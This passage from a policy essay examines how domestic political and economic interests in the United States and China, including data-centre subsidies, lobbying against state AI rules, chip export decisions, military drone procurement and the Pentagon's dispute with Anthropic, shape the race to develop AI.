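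More recent estimates are much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. He estimates that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026 and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Extra spending on data centres had reached 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which don't count towards American output. Goldman Sachs economists put the effect of AI investment on growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

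Furman's 92% is a share of one half-year's growth, with no deduction for imported equipment, while his 0.3% is how much larger the economy is because of the building. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI.

Share prices may give politicians a stronger reason to protect the industry. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. Including the stock market boom doubles his estimate of the GDP gain to 0.6%. If both booms ended, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year, well short of a recession. A president might still want to avoid that slowdown before an election, and people with retirement savings would notice falling share prices sooner than slower growth.

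Imports also weaken the comparison with the German fleet. German workers built the battleships in German yards, largely from German steel. Most of the money for an American data centre goes on equipment from abroad, so each dollar supports fewer domestic jobs and gives fewer voters a reason to defend the spending.

### SB 1047

American technology companies were citing competition with China to oppose regulation well before the current AI boom. The AI Now Institute found this argument in campaigns against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a broad AI accountability bill, none of which Congress passed.

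In 2024, the fight was over SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut the model down. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

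The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor isn't responsible for national defence but does have to worry about companies leaving the state, so local jobs and tax revenue may have mattered more to Newsom than competition with China. A year later he signed a narrower law that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

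### Pre-emption

By 2025 the industry's main concern was that every state might write its own AI law. OpenAI told the White House that a "patchwork" of rules could undermine American leadership, and Google asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws on the most advanced models. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, warned that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations".

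In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. This resembled logrolling, because members who wanted the bill's tax cuts had to accept the moratorium too. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill but later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. Seventeen Republican governors, who stood to lose power over their own states regardless of what China did, also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

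The administration then tried other methods. Its AI Action Plan proposed directing federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and pre-emption remained one of the main issues dividing the AI political networks in the 2026 midterms.

Conflicting state laws cost companies money. If 20 states each required a different safety report costing $200,000, a company operating in all of them would pay $4 million. That might ruin a start-up but would mean little to Google. The cost falls sharply if states copy one another, because one report can then satisfy many of them. It is highest when the laws contradict each other and no single product can comply with them all.

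These costs are an argument for a single national rule, whether strict or lenient. The House moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one. Someone who objected only to the patchwork of state rules would have had little reason to prefer the moratorium to a national safety standard.

### The postponed order

In spring 2026 the White House prepared an order on AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Most of it directed the government to strengthen its own defences. It also set up a voluntary process through which developers could give officials and trusted partners early access to a powerful model, so they could find and fix vulnerabilities before its release. The draft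 explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to attend. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start. David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly said some in the industry feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". In the same remarks, he also said AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

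Twelve days later, Trump signed a similar order without a ceremony. It let the government review models for up to 30 days before release if their developers agreed. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window, which they considered a real drawback in a fast-moving race but worth accepting. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models. O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order.

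Trump refused to sign the order on 21 May, then signed it on 2 June. No obvious change in China explains the reversal, so domestic politics seems to have changed the policy. But there was domestic pressure both for and against the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it, and days before the cancelled ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. The leading developers had been ready to stand beside the president as he signed. Sacks's call may have delayed the order and perhaps shortened the review, but it did not stop the policy.

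### The Regulation Sacrifice

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the reasoning behind these campaigns "Regulation Sacrifice". By this reasoning, every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight, so a country should win first and regulate later. This makes sense only if rules slow developers enough to matter, a lead gained by dropping rules will last, and being first adds more to security than haste takes away.

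The paper's main evidence that leads don't last is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On a popular ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over this period the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and far more private investment. But there can be a larger gap on difficult tasks even when users' preferences differ little. And a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems take over AI research, as the dominance doctrine assumes.

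*Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws mostly on evidence from other industries to address whether rules slow innovation. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision. The scheme cut the time to approval by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been more promising to begin with. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included charging drug companies fees to pay for the reviews. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one. But a review of nearly ten months is still far slower than no review, and could use up an entire lead in AI if that lead is measured in months.

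The paper also points out that Chinese developers face rules too. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. That undermines the claim that China's developers race without restrictions, but it also shows that rules can cause serious delays. The paper accepts that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. An AI rule could do similar damage if small developers had to meet requirements designed for the largest ones.

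It is unclear whether being first makes a country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that fast, lightly governed development makes cyberattacks easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually produces systems that nobody can control. The example of Claude Mythos supports parts of the case for both speed and caution. Because an American company built the model first, American banks and technology firms could use it to look for weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. But they had that time only because Anthropic limited access to the model, since an immediate public release would have given attackers the same tool.

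Few politicians need to believe the Regulation Sacrifice in its extreme form to oppose a bill. A senator can accept that some rules are worth a delay and still think that a particular bill would cause too much delay for too little safety. Refuting the extreme form doesn't settle whether the senator is right, because that depends on how long the delay would be and how much risk the bill would remove. Companies usually know more than legislators about both, and they bear a much larger share of the losses from delay than of the risk.

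### Selling chips to China

Business interests do not always favour confrontation. Export controls cut Nvidia off from a huge market, while security hawks want to deny China the chips altogether. To comply with earlier limits, Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20. China then told its companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that some White House officials saw the H20's failure as a win for Chinese chipmakers and began looking for another approach.

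In December 2025, days after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that the company could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Han (2025) described the decision as Nvidia's latest lobbying win. Officials had considered options from a total ban to open sales, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. They settled on allowing the H200 while keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China.

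The government published detailed rules in January 2026. Newsday reported that Nvidia had to keep enough chips available for American buyers and submit the exported ones for outside review. China could not use them for military purposes or import more than half as many as Nvidia sold to US customers. The lobbying win had produced no H200 sales to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

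Security advice on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was divided. Supporters of the sales argued that Huawei already offered systems of similar performance, and that China would be easier to keep behind if its developers relied on American chips. Opponents thought the chips would help China build more powerful AI, including for military use. Trump's own case was largely domestic. California Insider's *Trump Tells Xi US Will Ship Nvidia H200 Chips to 'Approved Customers'* quotes his promise that the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and reports that the United States would receive 25% of the sales. That payment is hard to explain on security grounds, because it does not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army.

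Loosening the export controls meant doing less to slow a rival, but it did not limit AI in either country. Nvidia profits when more customers build more AI, wherever they are. AI Now Institute notes that the company also promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that every nation should be able to produce its own AI, which would give Nvidia more governments to sell to. A company in this position has as much commercial reason to oppose an agreement to slow AI development as to oppose export controls.

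### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres can reverse the usual pattern of concentrated benefits and widely shared burdens. People who live nearby put up with the construction and worry about their water and electricity bills, while any benefit from an American lead in AI is spread across the country. A completed data centre also employs few people for its size. The neighbours therefore have more reason to organise than the average supporter of American leadership, and they live close enough to meet in person.

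Some in the industry have tried to use the race narrative against opponents of data centres. Transformer reported that Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, claimed a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign was trying to persuade Americans to stop building them. Such propaganda may exist, but opponents in the August 2026 survey gave ordinary local reasons for their views.

Washington can speed up federal permits and offer federal land, but cities and counties usually control zoning. A county commissioner who approves an unpopular data centre may lose the next election even if the project benefits the country. Developers can try to win local support by paying for new power lines or contributing to local schools, or they can look for a county that wants the tax revenue.

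## Military procurement

Governments subsidise data centres and chip factories, but they buy weapons outright. A company that makes military drones may have only one large customer, which usually buys them because of a foreign rival. Like the beneficiaries of subsidies, the people who depend on these orders want them to continue, and they could lose them if the rivalry eases or an agreement limits the weapon.

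### From a stated need to a factory in Ohio

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones whose AI software lets them fly alongside crewed fighters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* explains that the service reached its planning figure of 1,000 drones by assuming two for each of 500 advanced fighters. The figure was therefore based on the fleet the Air Force wanted rather than on a count of Chinese aircraft. But Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* also links the plan to worries about missile capacity, pilot shortages and losses in a long war against an opponent such as China.

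The Defense Department requested $2.58 billion for CCA in the 2027 fiscal year, its first request to include money for buying the drones as well as developing them. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows little opposition in Congress. The House voted to authorise $2.44 billion, and the Senate Armed Services Committee backed the full request. House appropriators, whose bills provide the money, proposed $2.54 billion.

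In June 2026, while Congress was still considering that request, the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. It would not disclose their value, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

Anduril builds its version, the Fury, near Columbus, Ohio. The state committed to the factory almost a year before the production contract. Associated Press' *Ohio awards $310 million to US defense contractor* (2025) reports that Anduril must create 4,008 jobs and invest at least $910.5 million within ten years to receive a $310 million grant. According to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026), a state tax credit could be worth another $450 million. That would bring Ohio's contribution to about $190,000 per promised job. In July 2026 the factory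 had about 140 workers. When the first drone left the production line that month, with the Ohio flag on its rudder, Governor Mike DeWine promoted the state's investment at the factory and called Ohio "the aerospace capital of the world" (WYSU, 2026).

| Stage | Who gains | Who could stop or shrink the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The Air Force, which gets a larger fleet and a stronger claim on the budget | The defence secretary or the president |
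| Budget request | The Air Force and the officers running the programme | The White House budget office |
| Committees | Legislators who can claim credit for local work | The four defence committees, either chamber, or the president by veto |
| Contract | Anduril, General Atomics and their investors | The Air Force, by ordering fewer drones |
| Jobs | Workers, suppliers and state politicians | Congress, in any later budget |

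Cancelling the drone programme becomes harder at each stage. At the start, cancellation would have disappointed some planners, but by 2035 it could eliminate 4,000 jobs in Ohio. The Air Force has at least tried to avoid depending on one company. It owns the software architecture, so it can move flight software between aircraft, and six companies are eligible to supply that software. It could therefore replace Anduril more easily than it could cancel the programme.

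### The iron triangle

Political scientists call the alliance of an armed service, a congressional committee and a contractor an "iron triangle". The service wants equipment, the contractor wants orders, and committee members want jobs for their constituents and donations for their campaigns. Each can help the other two, and outsiders rarely know enough about a weapon to object.

In several cases, legislators backed more in the 2027 budget than the Pentagon had requested. The Pentagon asked for one Black Hawk helicopter and five Chinooks, and the House voted to authorise seven Black Hawks and twelve Chinooks. The Pentagon wanted to drop the E-7A radar aircraft and requested no money for it, but the Senate Armed Services Committee backed $1.5 billion and House appropriators slightly more. Legislators may have been protecting factories, or they may have thought the Pentagon was wrong about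 what the forces needed. House appropriators also proposed cuts, and their total for the weapons tracked by the Congressional Research Service was $3.2 billion below the Pentagon's request.

These changes suggest that, for now, iron triangles may be slowing the move to autonomous weapons rather than driving an AI race, because they protect older weapons that compete for the same money. The largest increases for aircraft all went to crewed ones, while the uncrewed CCA got the requested sum or slightly less. Helicopter factories have employed people for decades, so many more voters depend on them than on a new drone plant with 140 workers.

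That could change if autonomous weapons get a military organisation of their own. The Pentagon wants to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with its own purchasing authority by October 2027. The general in charge would have the same reason to defend drone budgets that Air Force generals have to defend fighters. However, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has doubts about the plan.

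Evidence that local defence spending changes legislators' votes is mixed. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of the B-1 bomber found that ideology predicted senators' votes much better than the economic benefit to their states did. In 1990, James Lindsay reached a broadly similar conclusion about votes on strategic weapons. But in *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe found more support for military spending among legislators whose districts depended heavily on the defence industry. Dependence may matter more than the amount of money, because a city with many employers can absorb the loss of a defence plant more easily than a small town can.

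Studies of votes by the full House or Senate can also miss influence that legislators exert earlier, in committee. If a contractor spreads its work over nearly every state, researchers have few legislators without a local stake for comparison.

Military bases provide clearer evidence that legislators protect local defence jobs. Congress made closures so difficult that no major domestic base closed for about a decade after 1977. In 1988 it agreed to let an independent commission choose which bases to close, and legislators could block the list only as a whole. They probably would not have needed this arrangement if they had been willing to vote against local jobs. But protecting an existing base is different from favouring an arms race, and no published study seems to have tested whether defence jobs make legislators less willing to limit AI.

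### What the AI totals count

Pentagon spending on AI was small until recently. Transformer reports that the department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The figures for 2027 are far larger, but they overlap and many include things other than AI.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones: $53.6 billion in one-time money and $1 billion from the regular budget |
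| $46 billion | Computing infrastructure for AI, mostly government-owned |
| $102.5 billion | The $53.6 billion and $46 billion above, plus $2.9 billion for other AI projects |
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command systems, including the same $46 billion |

Most of these figures come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and the last comes from MeriTalk. Even the drone money is only partly for AI. It includes $14.4 billion for defending against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, compared with $4.5 billion for the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. The $46 billion for computing is most closely tied to a race for more powerful AI, since part of it would pay for a centre for training models.

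DAWG replaced Replicator, an earlier effort to field large numbers of cheap drones (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). DAWG started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to Trimble in *Debrief*, so the new request was more than 240 times as large.

Congress has enacted none of the $102.5 billion. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". They also had an institutional reason to dislike it, because reconciliation would have given the armed services committees control of the money. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Republicans had little time left to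 pass the package. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that it would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes a smaller increase for DAWG, an extra $3 billion. If this is added to the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about 7% of what the administration wanted, but almost 18 times what it started with.

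The contracts are harder to add up, because the published figure is often the most the government may spend, and the company may receive much less. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop military uses of their most advanced models. Palantir has won up to $10 billion in contracts for its data and AI software, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training and testing models, received a $249 million deal in 2022. *Pentagon's $54B Autonomous Warfare Bet* (Robotics Press, 2026) values a ten-year contract for Anduril's command software at $20 billion, but this figure is less well documented than the others.

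Anduril's business is selling to armed forces, but a $200 million military contract is a small part of OpenAI's or Google's business, and losing it would hardly change what either company wants from Washington.

### Officials, investors and suppliers

People often move between government and the companies that supply it, which critics call the revolving door. Christian Brose ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before he became Anduril's head of strategy. Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House committee on competition with China, left Congress in 2024 and went to run Palantir's defence business. In 2025 Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, and Steve Feinberg, a co-founder of the investment firm Cerberus, became deputy defence secretary. The Army also made four technology executives part-time officers that year, among them Palantir's chief technology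 officer.

Some of the ties involve investors. Transformer reports that David Sacks had invested in Palantir before he advised the White House on AI. Vice President JD Vance once worked at an investment firm belonging to Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, who put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

An official who hopes to work for a supplier has a reason not to cancel its contract. But the same official might impress future employers by negotiating hard, and the Pentagon needs people who understand software well enough to avoid buying bad products. Gallagher was already a China hawk when Palantir hired him, so the job can't explain his views, though his hiring may have shown other legislators that such views can lead to well-paid work. These career moves alone don't establish influence. Stronger evidence would be an official overruling the department's own experts to help a past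 or future employer.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it demanded that they be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account, in which it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

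On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Days later, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Defence Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

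The government argued that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and so has a say in what the military's software will do. The department feared that the company might change the model to block a task the department considered necessary and permitted under the contract. Commanders need to know that their tools will work, and one can reasonably argue that elected officials and the courts, not a supplier, should decide which lawful missions the military carries out. Ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed the risk, because other contractors could have built Claude into the systems they delivered.

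Two courts reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law applies to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's free speech rights.

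On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the company's motives made no difference. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. The administration opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

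If the department had only cancelled the contract, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the contract's value, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic has reason to emphasise its losses in court, and the appeals ruling leaves it free to sell to the rest of the government. But a firm with few customers outside the Pentagon could not survive the same treatment, and any supplier considering limits on its products now knows that it could lose much more than one sale.

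The two sides disagreed about how the military may use AI but agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China. Still, the case suggests that suppliers will find it expensive to impose restraint on a government that doesn't want it.

### Telling need from interest

Militaries also buy weapons to meet real threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites closer cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and munitions shortages that US operations exposed in 2026. It calculates that the committee's record budget would be 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

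The security dilemma can also drive rivalry in AI. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that states compete harder when they can't tell a rival's civilian technology from its military technology. Kot finds that American export controls on China broadened as Chinese companies, the state and the armed forces grew more closely connected, but acknowledges that a single case can't establish a general rule.

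If procurement interests were strong enough to drive a race, one might also expect the Pentagon to buy AI faster than it does. The senators complain that it is slow to adopt new technology. Defense One (2026) points out that the armed forces still have no doctrine for fighting with swarms of drones. The Air Force expects to be able to buy just over 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, far short of 1,000.

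Armed forces also have reasons to be cautious, since a drone that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy could kill its own side's pilots. The Air Force is making three companies compete over two six-month rounds to supply the CCA's software, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the product proves useful in combat. Such testing overlaps with what AI safety advocates want, but even a perfectly reliable weapon can add to an arms race.

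The CCA programme offers one way to separate military need from local interest. If the Air Force cut its planned fleet from 500 advanced fighters to 300, its original rule of two drones per fighter would call for 600 drones instead of 1,000. If officials still asked for 1,000, they would need a new reason, and analysts could check whether it came from new intelligence about China or from the states where the factories are. The armed services also send Congress annual lists of what they would buy with more money. An aircraft that a committee adds from the list has some military support, while one that isn't on the list and would be built in a committee member's district looks more like local interest.

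Another opportunity to test the effect of local politics comes in January 2027, when Democrats take over the defence committees. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith of Washington state will replace Mike Rogers of Alabama as chair of the House Armed Services Committee, and that Jack Reed of Rhode Island will replace Roger Wicker of Mississippi in the Senate. If factories in the new chairs' states start receiving extra money while assessments of China stay the same, local politics would be the most likely cause. Democrats may also have different military priorities, so it would be most useful to compare similar weapons built in different states.

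## Incentives in China and other countries

American legislators protect defence factories partly because their workers vote. Chinese officials never face a competitive election, but local governments in China have built thousands of data centres, many of them largely idle, partly because building them helped officials' careers. Democracies that trail both countries in AI also face political pressures. Since 2023, the French government, the British government and the European Union have each resisted, dropped or postponed AI rules while talking about economic growth.

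### Careers in a one-party state

The Chinese Communist Party justifies its rule by rising living standards and its claim to have made China strong, rather than by winning elections. AI could help with both, by raising output while the workforce shrinks and by giving the country a technology that rivals America's. Chinese leaders would therefore benefit politically at home from success in AI even if it did nothing for national security.

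The reward for local officials is promotion, which the Party's Organization Department controls from provincial governors down to township chiefs. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) used 3.7 million policy documents and work reports to study the leaders of China's prefectures, the level of government between province and county. They scored each leader separately on starting new policies and on adopting Beijing's policies early.

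Before 2013, a leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher was 8.2% more likely to be promoted, and compliance made no measurable difference. After Xi Jinping took power, innovation stopped predicting promotion, while a leader whose compliance score was one standard deviation higher was 7.8% more likely to be promoted. The result holds after accounting for local economic growth. The number of prefectures that a typical central policy reaches within three years has also since nearly tripled from about ten.

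These are correlations, and the data end in 2020, before ChatGPT's release. If the pattern still holds, a mayor's domestic reward for competing in AI depends on what Beijing wants. An ambitious mayor would have just as much reason to enforce limits on AI if Beijing asked for them. An American president lacks this leverage over governors because the president cannot promote them for complying.

Chinese ministries also compete for authority. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the science ministry led AI policy after 2017 and lost ground to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, from 2020. After ChatGPT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, gained a coordinating role. Even the order in which ministries sign a major regulation affects their budgets and their officials' careers. A ministry can gain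 authority by offering what the top leaders currently want, whether that is growth or control.

Companies want the state's money and approval. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale describes how this shapes their choices. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when agencies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts already required this in practice.

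Another source of state support is military-civil fusion, which Xi made a national strategy in 2015. It encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian companies and universities, and civilian industry to draw on military research. Successful suppliers have the same interest in continued military demand as American contractors. But military ties can also lead to foreign restrictions. The United States restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, alleging that its research helped modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu denied this. A company that needs foreign chips or customers therefore has a reason to avoid military ties or hide them.

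### How a national plan produced idle data centres

Chinese local governments were subsidising AI long before the current boom. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) counts 3,231 provincial policies containing AI-related keywords from 2011 to 2020. Local governments offered companies cash and tax breaks to adopt the technology. More recently, cities have subsidised computing power. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Beijing's municipal government sets aside 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) and Shenzhen's sets aside 500 million, covering up to half of a company's computing costs.

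In 2022 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to put data centres in western regions with cheap energy and use them to serve the big eastern cities. The aim was to coordinate construction, but local governments rushed to build. A Reuters investigation published by Malay Mail (2025) found the following:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| State investment in computing centres, 2023 | Over 2.4 billion yuan |
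| State investment, 2024 | 24.7 billion yuan |
| Projects cancelled in 2023 | 11 |
| Projects cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025 | Over 100 |
| Estimated share of capacity in use | 20% to 30% |

The estimate of use is less certain than the investment figures, because it comes from four people in or close to the industry rather than from procurement documents. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering real demand because they expected state bodies to become customers. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, writes in DigiChina's collection that local governments were racing to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply the power. Officials can claim credit for a new data centre when it opens, and may have changed posts before anyone checks how much of it is used.

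In July 2025, Xi complained about the duplication in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (Bloomberg Law, *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke*, 2025). By then the NDRC had begun a national review of data centres and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects.

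China's provinces remain enthusiastic about AI. *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (People's Daily, 2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the provinces' new five-year plans. Of the 31 provinces, 23 aim to strengthen or optimise their computing infrastructure and 27 plan to develop high-quality datasets. The Communist Party newspaper presents this as sensible specialisation. Some of it may be, since Ningxia's plans include data for its wine industry, and optimising infrastructure could mean making better use of existing computing centres.

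Copying is common across Chinese industrial policy. SCCEI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy* summarises an analysis by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu of nearly 3 million documents from 2000 to 2022. About 80% of industrial policies came from local governments. In cities that copied policies without adapting them, companies made smaller gains in sales, profits and productivity than in cities that devised their own. Stricter control from Beijing might reduce the duplication, but Luo and colleagues find that centrally promoted industrial policies fit local conditions worse.

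Some of the tenfold rise in Chinese state investment in 2024 came from provinces competing with one another, although an American analyst could easily have taken it for a crash programme to overtake the United States. A data centre that runs at a quarter of its capacity does little to help China catch up. The spare capacity could still become useful, because the industry ministry wants to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028. However, the centres use different chips, and many of those in western China respond too slowly for some uses.

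### Moving between control and growth

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen control of AI when they see China as technologically weak and tighten it when they see China as strong. A healthy economy also makes tighter control easier to afford.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
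| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, and leading in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Action against technology companies, and rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Looser rules |
| From early 2025 | Confident after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Uncertain when they wrote, with signs of more control |

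The best-documented change is China's easing of its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. In April the Cyberspace Administration drafted rules that would have required all of a system's training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. Chinese scholars proposed changes, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued three months later, were much easier to comply with. But it is hard to tell how far domestic incentives, rather than foreign rivalry, drove the change, because China's economic slump, ChatGPT and the American chip controls had all arrived within a few months of one another.

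The Party's wish to control China's largest technology companies explains the earlier crackdown on them better than rivalry with the United States does. As relations with the United States worsened, the Chinese government had strong reason to help these companies, but it stopped the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

Economic growth explains the rules less well than leaders' confidence does. Growth was healthy from 2017 to 2020, but the rules were still light. The technology was also too new for regulators to have written many. Four periods are too few to test the theory properly, and observers have to infer leaders' confidence partly from the policies it is supposed to explain.

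Since mid-2025, Beijing has pursued growth and control together. In its AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the State Council promised stronger financial support for AI across the economy. It also called for new AI legislation and better security assessments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* (2025). Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, up from six in the previous plan.

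Many of the new controls are meant to keep people and technology from leaving China. Early in 2026, Beijing began restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials became more worried about losing talent and technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

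On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
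- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or use.

Four Chinese models met the second condition at the time and none met the first. Companies must already register such exports, although the ministries are still preparing the final list.

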